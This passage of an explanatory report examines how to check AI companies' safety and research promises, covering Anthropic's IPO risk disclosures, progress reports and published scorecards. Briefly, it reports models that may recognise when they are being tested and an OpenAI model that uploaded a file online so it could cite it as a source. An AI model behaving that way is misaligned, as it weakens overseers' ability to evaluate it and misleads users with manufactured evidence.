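| SpaceX, for its June 2026 listing | About 38 | 277 | 14% |

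The Hindustan Times gives the figures for the draft and for SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* both give the count for the public version. The L.A. Times counts 318 pages in the public filing, nearly 100 of them on risks. Its figures probably differ because it counted different pages as part of the document. By any of these counts, the share of pages on risks is about twice as large in Anthropic's filing as in SpaceX's. Chakravorti puts the risk section at about 30% of the public version by word count.

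These numbers are weak evidence of anything except length. Companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks, according to Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted by CBS News who studies initial public offerings. SpaceX also earns much of its money from rockets and satellites, so AI should take up less of its filing. Some of Anthropic's pages deal with competition, computing costs and its unusual ownership. A checker would learn more by counting the sentences in which Anthropic promises to study a risk.

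### The prospectus beside the essays

Amodei was writing for the public while his company prepared these drafts. In September he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News. That forecast has a time frame and a scenario, so readers can check whether it comes true. In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". The worry is similar, but this warning has no time frame and ends with the effect on Anthropic's business.

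The two texts also differ on speed. In his essay, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. In the September draft, Anthropic told investors that new models increase customer use, and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. These statements are compatible if Anthropic would slow down only together with its rivals, which is how Mowshowitz interprets the public filing in a blog post. He also notes that Anthropic's core business plan relies on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Readers of the essay alone could easily miss how much Anthropic's business depends on continued speed.

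A similar contrast appeared in June. Days after Anthropic filed its first confidential draft, it suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its competitors agreed and someone could enforce it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions the post along with an old accusation that Anthropic engages in "doom marketing" by advertising its products as dangerously good.

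Anthropic's lawyers evidently considered its public warnings a legal risk. The company told investors that its statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes another warning that the company's views on safety may attract heightened scrutiny and disproportionate regulation. The filing also lists Amodei's reputation as a risk factor, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. These risks give the company a reason to describe its research less openly after listing, though its lawyers would presumably also object to exaggerating it.

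### Evasive or unusually frank?

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's prospectus understates both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He finds that it mentions existential risk (human extinction or something close to it) only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it treats the problem of controlling AI mostly as an ordinary engineering matter. He thinks this is because the company wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

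The wording that International Business Times quotes gives him some support. Anthropic wrote that concerns about catastrophic risk have been raised "both within our organization" and by outsiders, which leaves out who inside the company raised them and how likely they think a catastrophe is. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, had publicly put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Hindustan Times. An investor would learn more from that number than from a statement that people had raised concerns.

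Chakravorti objects that Anthropic's prospectus treats job loss, rogue agents and concentrated power as possible costs to the company itself. Before the filing was public, the website The State of AI predicted that lawyers would describe the risk of extinction as a risk of liability, regulation and damage to reputation. According to International Business Times, Anthropic also wrote that the perception of manipulation could bring lawsuits and scrutiny, whether or not real harm occurs. The warning may be true, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to finding out how often its models manipulate people.

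Chakravorti also compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks he compiled with the charity Oxfam. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI, and none of workers losing skills because they leave tasks to it. He proposes that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the risks to people other than investors. The comparison is useful, but a prospectus is meant to inform investors, and he chose the list he judged it against.

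Others found the filing remarkably open. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* reports that Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners, an investor in Anthropic, praised the filing's "unique set of disclosures". In the same interview he played down the alarm, saying that people were "just reacting to a draft". He had money at stake, so the filing's contents are better evidence of its openness than his praise. Anthropic told investors that its product might contribute to human extinction, a warning few if any companies had given before, and that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure.

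The most useful admission for a checker is Anthropic's more technical one that its models may notice when the company is testing them, which places "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Securities law gave Anthropic an incentive to disclose this, because buyers can sue over an important omission, so the admission doesn't prove unusual virtue. It is still more useful than a general statement that AI is dangerous, because it identifies a specific weakness in the company's own safety research and gives investors a reason to trust the results less.

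The two readings mostly concern different parts of the filing. Anthropic was frank about what could go wrong and about the limits of its tests, but much less informative about how likely the worst outcomes are and what it spends on preventing them. Someone checking a promise most needs to know about the spending and the research.

### Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

Large companies with older businesses write about AI in a more routine way. Alphabet warned in its annual report for 2024 that unintended consequences of its AI tools could affect human rights, privacy and employment, which could lead to lawsuits and damage its reputation. Microsoft's report for the year to June 2025 lists flawed algorithms, biased data, harmful content, and the possibility that its AI would become controversial because of its effects on society. Meta's report for 2024 includes a longer list, with election misinformation,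 discrimination and defamation among the risks, in a section on whether its AI projects will succeed.

These warnings are risk factors, which tell investors what could hurt the business, so they neither commit the companies to research nor show that the companies neglect it. Companies tend to repeat such passages from one year's report to the next with small changes, so an added or deleted sentence can be more informative than the whole passage.

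In a letter in April 2018, for example, Brin asked how AI might manipulate people. Ten months later, in its annual report for 2018, Alphabet warned investors that products using AI could raise ethical, technological and legal challenges that might hurt its brands and revenue. The focus had moved from harm to people to harm to the company. The annual report carried more legal weight than the letter, but it would have been less useful for finding out whether Google was studying manipulation.

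### What a public benefit corporation must report

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so they have a reporting duty that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta don't have. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* explains that such a company must report on its progress at least once every two years, while HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations* describes updates to shareholders "only once every other year", which the company need not make public.

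Section 366 of Delaware's General Corporation Law resolves the difference. The company must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years, so two years is the longest permitted gap rather than a fixed schedule. It doesn't have to publish the statement or have anyone audit it, although its charter or bylaws may require publication, more frequent statements or the use of an outside standard. The statement must cover both the public benefit named in the charter and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. It has four required parts:

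- the objectives that the board has set
- the standards that the board has chosen for measuring progress
- objective facts, based on those standards, about how far the company has met the objectives
- an assessment of its success

The company must therefore provide facts, but its board decides which facts are relevant. If the board set no objective for research on manipulation, the statement could omit the subject and still comply. Experts quoted by Boston 25 News thought Anthropic had left itself wide leeway in how to measure its benefit to society. Even a charter that mentions research may not commit the company to studying social risks. According to CNA, OpenAI's charter includes "conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research" as a way of pursuing its mission. Work on a more profitable chatbot would fit that description.

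Anthropic has promised more than the statute requires. In the foreword to the *2026 Public Benefit Report*, its president, Daniela Amodei, wrote that the company would publish the report annually and that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take" its claim of progress "on faith". The report assesses Anthropic against five goals, including "The technical problems of AI safety are solved" and "AI's benefits are shared by everyone". These goals are ambitious and depend on many other people, so a company could do excellent research and still fall short of them, or see progress that it did little to cause.

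Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures about public benefit describe effort rather than results. The foreword does contain some results, such as the World Health Organization's Africa office using Claude to write a report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. But these examples show what Claude can do for its users and don't cover what Anthropic has learned about the harm Claude might cause.

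Stockholders have only a limited way to enforce the duty behind these reports. They can sue if directors fail to balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of the people affected, but only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At the $2 trillion valuation that the press expected for Anthropic, 2% would have been $40 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply. A pension fund could easily meet it. Winning would be harder, because the law protects directors who make informed and disinterested decisions, and few court rulings show where that protection ends. People affected by the company's AI can't sue this way unless they also own enough shares.

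## Reading a company's own progress report

Companies mostly decide whether and how to report on their voluntary commitments. Several of the largest report at least once a year. These reports save a checker a lot of searching, but the company chooses what goes into them. A report is more useful if it quotes the promises, goes through them one by one, gives quantities and admits shortfalls, and if someone outside the company has checked it.

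### What the companies publish

Anthropic has a web page on how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, which it updated on 23 July 2026, and it archives older versions every half-year. The page groups activities by theme, such as cybersecurity or societal impact, and most entries end with a line of "Related Commitments" naming the pledges the work is meant to serve, often three or four. Anthropic summarises the pledges at the end of the page and links to the originals, so readers have to open those and match them to the work themselves.

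The tags are an unreliable guide to the evidence. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, which include prioritising research on societal risks, but it didn't put the Seoul tag on its entries for economic research or public benefit research. A checker who followed only the tags would miss these entries, which are the company's best evidence. Anthropic did put the tag on an entry about identifying risks, which mentions studying "societal impacts like representation and discrimination". Anthropic's archived copy of the page from August 2025 includes the 2023 White House commitments in its list of eight pledges, but no activity has their tag. Much of the listed work would probably count towards those commitments, but readers have to guess which activities do.

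Anthropic doesn't specify which commitments it is meeting and which it is still working towards, but comparing versions of the page can show this. In August 2025 it was "implementing" one tool to detect previously unknown child abuse images and another to detect intimate pictures shared without consent. By July 2026 it was using the first on Claude.ai and still implementing the second. The page had set no deadline, so Anthropic hadn't broken a promise, but someone who read only the newer version wouldn't know that the work had already taken eleven months.

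Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) follows the steps of a risk-management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so a reader interested in a particular pledge has to search for it. Among its many figures, the report states that between July 2025 and June 2026 Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features and products before release, as well as more than 450 "sensitive uses". Readers also need to know what each percentage is a share of. Microsoft writes in one place that over 30% of the sensitive uses involved agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and in another that 30% of the 2,500 releases did. Both may be true, but the first is about 135 cases and the second about 750.

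Microsoft also describes research on social risks. Its researchers are studying which product designs help people rely on AI appropriately, and it has held workshops with teenagers to write guidance on AI companions. In the foreword, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, says the report describes "where important challenges remain". That is more open than listing only successes, but a company can describe remaining challenges without saying whether it missed any commitments.

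Google published its latest yearly report in February. In the announcement, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, Richardson and King (2026) present the report as an account of how Google applies its AI Principles. The only figure they give for people affected is the 700 million covered by flood forecasting. That forecasting may save lives, but it is research that uses AI, not research on AI's social risks. PC Gamer, in *The AI era is no longer a distant promise*, judged that Google seemed as focused on promoting AI's benefits as on reducing its harms.

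OpenAI's reporting is spread over several documents. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published six cases of unexpected behaviour by its models. In one, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. These are real admissions, but they concern what the models did, so they can't show whether OpenAI kept its promises to do research.

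When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required its for-profit company to publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission. This is a closer equivalent to the other companies' reports. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, wrote in September that the first was due soon and proposed eight topics for it. All eight concern governance or safety decisions, so OpenAI could fully satisfy the group without reporting any research on job loss or manipulation. One of the group's requests would improve any of these reports: it wants OpenAI to give specific numbers for its safety committee's resources, rather than general categories of support, so that outsiders can follow them over time.

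### Reports under the Hiroshima process

In 2023, the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima AI Process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a voluntary reporting scheme for the code. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the scheme's questions are based on the code's 11 actions, and the first round, which began in February 2025, produced 25 reports.

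Because everyone answers the same questions, these reports should be easier to compare than the companies' own. The research section of the original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, includes a question about what research or investment the organisation is pursuing to minimise socio-economic or environmental risks from AI. This is the right question for a checker, but organisations answer it in free text and needn't give an amount, a date or a publication. Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, found that companies benefited from documenting their practices. They also found that the flexible format let many kinds of organisation take part, but made the reports harder to compare and left their purpose and audience unclear.

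OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers that question in two paragraphs. OpenAI mentions academic discussions and joint projects but concedes that "much of this work is in preliminary stages". It adds that its new chief economist has set up workstreams that "will answer rigorous and relevant questions about the economics of AI". It gives no budget, staff numbers or deadline. When asked about its part in research on AI safety and risk evaluation, it refers readers to an earlier answer, which is about labelling AI-generated content. It gives better evidence in a reply about working with outside groups, which links to a published estimate of how language models might affect different occupations. Reading the whole of such a report can therefore prevent a reader from wrongly concluding that the company has nothing to show.

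In its filing, Anthropic (2025) answered the question about socio-economic risks by directing readers to two entries on its own web page, and it answered nearly every other question in much the same way. Anthropic tags those two entries on the page as work towards the Hiroshima code. Counting the page and the filing as two sources would therefore count the same evidence twice. Anthropic has since rewritten the page, so readers need the archived version to see what it was reporting in April 2025.

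The OECD warns on its list of submissions that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them and that taking part doesn't certify compliance with the code. Companies confirm only that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyses 20 of the first reports, but because it relies on what companies wrote about themselves, it isn't independent evidence that they did what they reported.

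The OECD (2026) launched a simpler second version in May 2026, with separate questions for companies that develop models and those that only use them. It invites companies to update their reports yearly, and on 2 October it published new ones from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Because the questions have changed, the answers won't be exactly comparable to those from 2025. A checker can still look for what became of work that a company described as new or preliminary in its first report. For OpenAI, a checker can look for what its economic workstreams have published.

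| Report | How it treats the promises | Quantities | Shortfalls | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, web page, July 2026 | By theme, with tags; pledges summarised at the end | Some, including for economic research | "Working towards" some pledges, without specifying which | None named for the page; outsiders review its separate risk reports |
| Microsoft, 2026 | By risk-management step | Many, largely reviews and training | Remaining challenges and reported issues | Work with outside testers, which is not an audit of the report |
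| Richardson and King for Google, February 2026 | By Google's own principles | One, for people reached by flood forecasts | None in the announcement | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI, Hiroshima report, April 2025 | By the OECD's questions | None in the answer on socio-economic risks | Some research still preliminary | Not checked by the OECD |
| Anthropic, Hiroshima report, April 2025 | By the OECD's questions, mostly with links to its own page | None in the answer on socio-economic risks | None | Not checked by the OECD |

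### One entry taken apart

Anthropic's entry on economic research is among the easiest parts of its page to check, but it includes some statements that nobody could test alongside those that an outsider could prove false. The table compares lines from this entry with two from the page's entry on risk assessment.

| What Anthropic writes | What would prove it false |
|---|---|
| It has published six Economic Index reports since February 2025 | Finding only five |
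| Each one analyses millions of anonymised Claude conversations | A smaller sample in a report's methods section or data |
| It has offered research grants of $10,000 to $50,000 | No sign of an offer, or offers of other amounts |
| It announced a $200 million research fund in June 2026 | No such announcement |
| Its programme exists to help society understand AI's economic transformation | Almost nothing, because this is a purpose |
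| It "may employ" nine techniques for assessing risks | Nothing, because it would be true if Anthropic used none of them |
| Its research teams "actively investigate potential future risks" | Staff records showing that no one did, which outsiders can't see |

The first two lines are the strongest because Anthropic publishes the reports and is releasing the data behind them. The line on grants leaves more out. Anthropic doesn't say how many grants it offered, to whom, or whether it has paid them. In the archived page of August 2025, Anthropic wrote that it "will offer" grants in this range, and by July 2026 it wrote that it had offered them. Since Anthropic now claims to have followed through, a checker has reason to ask for the list of recipients. The line on the new fund proves only that the fund was announced.

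Anthropic introduces a list of techniques with the words "may employ", so it hasn't committed itself to using any of them on a particular model. The wording was the same in August 2025. But in the same list, Anthropic also states that it has worked with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and that it has achieved an international standard for managing AI. These are claims about the past that the other parties could contradict. A checker should therefore go through such a list item by item and keep only the claims with a verb in the past or present tense and something to count or look up.

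Vague claims can also be useful if they link to specific work. Anthropic writes that it "regularly" publishes research on societal impacts, which could mean monthly or every other year. In the archived version, that claim links to a study of how persuasive its models are. The study is better evidence than the word "regularly" because a reader can see what Anthropic studied and when.

### Activity, output and effect

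Progress reports mix claims about activities, outputs and effects, which each need different evidence. An activity is something the company did, such as holding a workshop or setting up a team. An output is something the work produced that other people can inspect, such as a paper or a dataset. An effect is a change the work caused in the company's products or in the world.

Microsoft reports that 99% of employees completed its latest business conduct training, in which responsible AI is a prominent topic. This figure measures an activity and doesn't show what anyone learned. Anthropic's six Economic Index reports, by contrast, are outputs. An economist can read them, reuse the data and disagree with the conclusions.

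Companies less often claim that their work had an effect. Anthropic writes that it used feedback from experts at Thorn, a child-safety organisation, on the signs of grooming to update its detection systems and its rules for users. If that is accurate, the outside advice changed the product. Showing that fewer children came to harm as a result would take data on abuse before and after the change, and some way to rule out other causes. Google's figure of 700 million is the number of people its flood forecasts cover. Showing an effect would take evidence of something like fewer deaths in floods.

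The wording of a promise determines what evidence is enough. If a company promised to study job loss, a published study with a method and findings fulfills the promise, even if no government acts on it. The company doesn't need to show that fewer jobs were lost, because it never promised that. A workshop on job loss would be weak evidence, because people can meet without investigating anything. The workshop would be enough if the company had promised only to "engage with experts", but that is a weak promise.

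These reports tend to consist mostly of activities, such as workshops and new research teams, probably because activities are the easiest to count and happen every year whatever the research finds. Activities still give a checker something to follow up, since a company that reports a new research team one year should have some output to report a year or two later. Outsiders also turn these reports into scores, and if they give a workshop the same credit as a study, they reward companies for holding more workshops.

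### Reasons for giving little detail

OpenAI describes its training data only "at a high level" because of trade secrets, and it weighs openness against security and confidentiality when deciding what to share about incidents. Both are reasonable grounds for limiting disclosure on those subjects. But OpenAI doesn't give either reason in its short answer on socio-economic research, and neither would explain much of what is missing there.

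Security concerns do apply to some social research. A study of manipulation might identify the instructions that make a model most effective at deceiving people, and a company would be right to withhold those. It could still publish the number of participants, an outline of the method and the size of the effect. Research on real conversations also raises privacy problems, because users may have written about their health or their families. One way round this is to anonymise the conversations, as Anthropic does for its index, which comes with a public dataset. Microsoft used aggregated data from its Copilot assistant, with identifying details removed, and found that nearly one in five health conversations involved someone assessing their own symptoms.

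Trade secrets are a weaker excuse for withholding details of a study of jobs or fairness than for withholding details of how a company trains its models. A competitor would probably gain little from learning that four people had spent a year studying job loss and would report in June. An exact research budget or figures on which industries use a product could interest a rival, but the company could give a range instead.

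Anthropic gives a different reason for grouping its activities as it does. It says its pledges overlap considerably in what they require on safety, security and responsible development. Anthropic could use a table that quoted each promise once and pointed to the shared evidence. This would avoid needlessly repeating the same account of its security under every pledge, and it would also show where the pledges differ. For example, the OECD asks what research Anthropic is pursuing, and an account of its economic research fully answers that question. The Seoul promise was to prioritise research on societal risks, so to show it had done this, Anthropic would also have to report how much it spends on this research compared with its other work.

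## Turning a promise into questions that can be scored

Two people can read the same progress report and disagree about whether a company kept its promise if neither decided beforehand what would count. A checker can reduce this problem by breaking the promise into yes-or-no indicators with written criteria. Wang and colleagues did this for the White House commitments of 2023 and published their evidence for every answer, so readers can recount the scores and judge the criteria themselves. The scores are useful for comparing what companies disclose about safety, but they are little help in checking the promise to "prioritize research on societal risks", because none of the 30 indicators directly covers it.

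### From eight commitments to 480 answers

Sixteen companies signed the commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The first round, in July, covered only models more powerful than any the industry had yet released, while the second, in September, covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Read strictly, the July text requires little of a company whose models are never the industry's most powerful. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024. For Microsoft, they chose Phi-4, which it developed itself, rather than the OpenAI models it resells.

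They worked in five steps:

1. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, with between two and seven for each commitment. To stay close to the promises, they took the indicators from the official wording.
2. They collected the companies' own documents, such as blog posts, research papers, technical reports and policies. They then ran a standard query for every company and indicator through the AI search service Perplexity and read the pages it found. They ignored press reports, leaks and outside analyses, and stopped collecting on 31 December 2024.
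3. Two of the researchers separately answered all 30 questions for all 16 companies, which makes 480 answers each. They recorded a source and a quotation for each answer.
4. When the two disagreed, all four researchers discussed the answer until they settled it. They also used the disagreements to write more specific criteria.
5. They added up each company's yeses and divided by 30.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6%, which the researchers call substantial. But two people answering yes or no at random would also agree about half the time. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. If each scorer said yes about half the time, as in the final scores, kappa is (0.756 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.51, which many researchers would call moderate. The scorers settled the other 117 answers by discussion.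 The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments, so another team using the same documents could reasonably get somewhat different scores.

### What happened to the seventh commitment

The heading of the seventh commitment concerns research on societal risks, including research on "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and protecting privacy". The text underneath is a broader list: trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy, protecting children and managing AI's risks. Wang and colleagues took four indicators from this list and none from the heading. The longer version of their paper sets out what earned a yes:

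- **Trust and safety teams:** the company names such a team and gives it enough resources and authority to deal with risks.
- **Safety research:** the company produces research, or develops tools for safeguards and safety tests.
- **Privacy:** the company reduces the privacy risks of what its models generate or of storing users' data.
- **Child protection:** the company works with organisations such as Thorn against child abuse images, or designs its services and tools to prevent such misuse.

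Only the second indicator is explicitly about research, and a company can meet it with a software tool. The indicators omit the word "prioritize", so the researchers never compared a company's work on social risks with its other work. They also omit bias and discrimination, although the heading names both.

Adobe's score shows a drawback of this change. The researchers found that Adobe had done research on AI fairness, and cited a paper on bias and fairness in language models, but they gave Adobe no point because they didn't consider fairness research to be safety research. That decision was defensible under the indicator they had written. But Adobe had promised to prioritise research on bias, and it got a zero for the work that best matched that promise. The criteria for child protection similarly exclude paying for outside research on child abuse images, even though the commitment is supposed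 to be about research.

The table gives the answers on the seventh commitment from the longer version and the overall scores from the proceedings.

| Company | Trust and safety team | Safety research | Privacy | Child protection | Seventh commitment | All 30 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 | 77% |
| Salesforce | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 or 4 of 4 | 50% |
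| Amazon | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 4 | 67% |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 4 | 67% |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 4 | 73% |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 4 | 83% |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 4 | 80% |
| Apple | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 of 4 | 13% |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 of 4 | 43% |
| IBM | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 of 4 | 53% |
| Inflection | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 of 4 | 37% |
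| Palantir | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 4 | 37% |
| Adobe | No | No | No | Yes | 1 of 4 | 37% |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No | No | 1 of 4 | 50% |
| Scale AI | No | Yes | No | No | 1 of 4 | 37% |
| Stability AI | No | No | No | Yes | 1 of 4 | 37% |

The researchers contradict themselves about Salesforce. They give it the point for trust and safety teams in the company's table, but in their text they name only Google and Inflection as earning it. If Salesforce gets three points, the companies have 35 yeses out of a possible 64, an average of 55%.

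Anthropic came second overall and Apple last, yet they tied on the seventh commitment. Only 4 of the 30 indicators cover that commitment, so a company could fail all four and still score 87%, more than any company achieved. The answers to those four are therefore a better guide to a company's research on social risks than its overall score.

The answers also need checking against the evidence behind them. Twelve companies got a yes for safety research, but OpenAI's was for its Preparedness Framework, which is a safety framework rather than a study. Nvidia's was for a toolkit that helps developers build safer chatbots. Apple's yes has better support, because the researchers cited a published paper on making language models less toxic. Google earned all four points by reviewing products before launch, publishing safety and privacy research, and working with child-protection groups. It would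 have earned them even if it had never studied jobs or manipulation, two of the subjects Brin raised in his letter.

### Recounting the scores

OpenAI's table in the longer version has 25 yeses out of 30, or 83.3%. It lost points on detecting threats from insiders, reporting its model's limitations, reporting appropriate uses, empowering a trust and safety team, and helping citizens understand AI. Apple has four yeses out of 30, or 13.3%. It earned them for safety research, privacy, describing what its models can do, and belonging to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. All 16 companies earned the last two.

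The reported average varies. The longer version and the proceedings' web page give 52%. In the paper printed in the proceedings, the abstract gives 54% and the results section gives 53.3%. The individual scores in that results section add up to 252 yeses out of 480, or 52.5%, which doesn't quite match any of these figures. An average of 53.3% would need 256 yeses.

The company tables in the longer version can account for the missing four. They list 14 yeses for Palantir and 16 for Salesforce, but the printed scores correspond to 11 and 15. Palantir's extra three are for protecting model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. It got them by default because the scorers didn't think it developed frontier models. The differences are too small to affect the researchers' conclusions. The best figure to cite is the 53% from the results section of the proceedings version, with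 that version named, because it also corrects several company scores that were wrong in the longer version's text.

The researchers' method of combining the answers matters more than these slips. They counted every indicator equally, so public reporting, which has seven indicators, counts more than three times as much as rewards for outsiders who report flaws, which has two. When the longer version gives the eight commitments equal weight, the mean falls to 48%.

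Companies also earned points for promises that didn't apply to them. Eight of the 16 had no flagship model that generated sound or images, but they nearly always got the four points for labelling such content. Without those four indicators, Anthropic would have 20 of 26, or 77% instead of 80%, and Scale AI would fall from 37% to 27%. A third possible answer, "not applicable", would have avoided this.

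### What a yes or a no can show

A "no" means only that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence. They point out that the companies never promised to publish what they were doing, except in the sixth commitment, on public reporting.

The researchers' recorded reasons show that they gave zeros in two different situations, which the percentages don't distinguish. On privacy and child protection, they gave 11 zeros, all because they found nothing relevant. On trust and safety teams, ten zeros went to companies where they found something but judged it insufficient. OpenAI, for instance, had set up a Safety and Security Committee, but the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team. A company that says nothing may still have done the work, while one that describes something else has at least given readers something to assess.

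Searches can also miss documents. Anthropic got a zero on privacy because the scorers found no relevant evidence. Yet in December 2024, shortly before the cutoff, it had published a description of Clio, a tool for studying how people use Claude without exposing individual conversations. The scorers might have considered Clio and rejected it, but they don't mention it in their recorded reason. They acknowledge that companies bury or remove documents and that their own collection is incomplete.

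A yes means that a company met a minimum standard, not that it did the work well. The researchers chose this standard deliberately and gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with those steps. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A stricter scorer could have withheld the point. The researchers also doubted whether commitments this general mean much.

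They excluded outside sources because they considered this fairer to the companies, which can then control their scores through what they publish. But this also excluded most of the evidence that could contradict a company. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, largely based on its own report on its o1 model. A few months earlier, Transformer had relayed a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed the internal testing of another model, GPT-4o, through in a week. An insider told the Post, "We basically failed at the process," but the researchers' rules excluded this testimony.

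The two also differ over OpenAI's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Transformer reported that the scheme excluded problems with the models themselves, which the commitment covers. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both available points for bounties, including one for covering such problems. They cited the scheme's announcement, published in April 2023, three months before OpenAI signed. When an answer relies on a company's description of its own programme, the programme's rules are worth reading too.

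That date also makes it hard to tell whether the promise changed anything. The researchers searched for work from the beginning of 2023, half a year before the first companies signed, and some of their evidence is older. Salesforce's point for child protection rests on a 2019 source. Apple earned its privacy point partly for Private Cloud Compute, a system for processing users' AI requests, which it had announced the month before it signed. The score therefore can't show that the White House got anything it wouldn't have had anyway. Counting such work isn't necessarily wrong, though, because a company that promises to keep doing something keeps its promise by continuing. The researchers recommend that companies report publicly, perhaps six months after making a commitment, on what they did and whether the commitment led them to do anything differently.

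The evidence behind the scores also stops at the end of 2024, so it doesn't include Anthropic's Economic Index reports, which began two months later. None of the indicators would have fitted those reports well anyway.

### Two other scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and relies on expert judgement. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a questionnaire, up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each of 37 indicators.

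Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The letter grades exaggerate some differences, since OpenAI's average of 2.28 on the American scale, where an A is worth 4, was only 0.02 short of a C+. News reports can also get the order wrong, so it is best to take ranks from the index itself. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* swaps two of the institute's ranks, placing DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

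Two of the indicators concern research: a company's technical safety research and its support for safety research by outsiders. Both belong to the area called "existential safety", which is about catastrophes on the largest scale and also covers the company's overall strategy and internal monitoring. The experts graded the area as a whole, so the best grade there, a D+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, doesn't measure research alone. A separate area, "current harms", is mostly about products and conduct, including safety benchmarks, privacy and military use. A company could therefore have an excellent research programme on job loss and gain little or nothing from it in the index.

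The experts can assess differences in quality that a yes-or-no score doesn't capture, such as whether a research programme that has published papers is deep or trivial. But outsiders can't retrace how the panel reached its result, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and lets each expert choose the weights. The institute does publish the evidence it gave the experts.

Some indicators also reward companies for cooperating with the institute, such as by answering its questionnaire or endorsing the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised. Mistral did not return the questionnaire and came last. It told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach of releasing models for others to download and modify, NDTV reported. The objection may explain part of its grade, but it doesn't explain the institute's finding that Mistral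 had published no full safety framework, because developers of open models can write one too.

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers score companies' disclosure on 100 indicators. According to Wang and colleagues, these range from the data and computing power behind a model to its distribution and impact on society. Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman helped create the index and were also two of the four researchers who scored the White House commitments, so the two projects use similar methods and shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

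The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and what effects this has. The lack of information about use matters for social research, because economists outside a company can hardly study its effect on jobs without knowing who uses its models and for what. But a company earns points for publishing information, whether or not it has studied the consequences itself.

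| | White House scores | AI Safety Index | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | 2025 | July 2026 | December 2025 |
| Companies | 16 | 9 | 13 |
| What it measures | Public evidence of keeping eight commitments | Safety practices | Disclosure about models and their use |
| Who grades | The four researchers | Seven outside experts | The index's research team |
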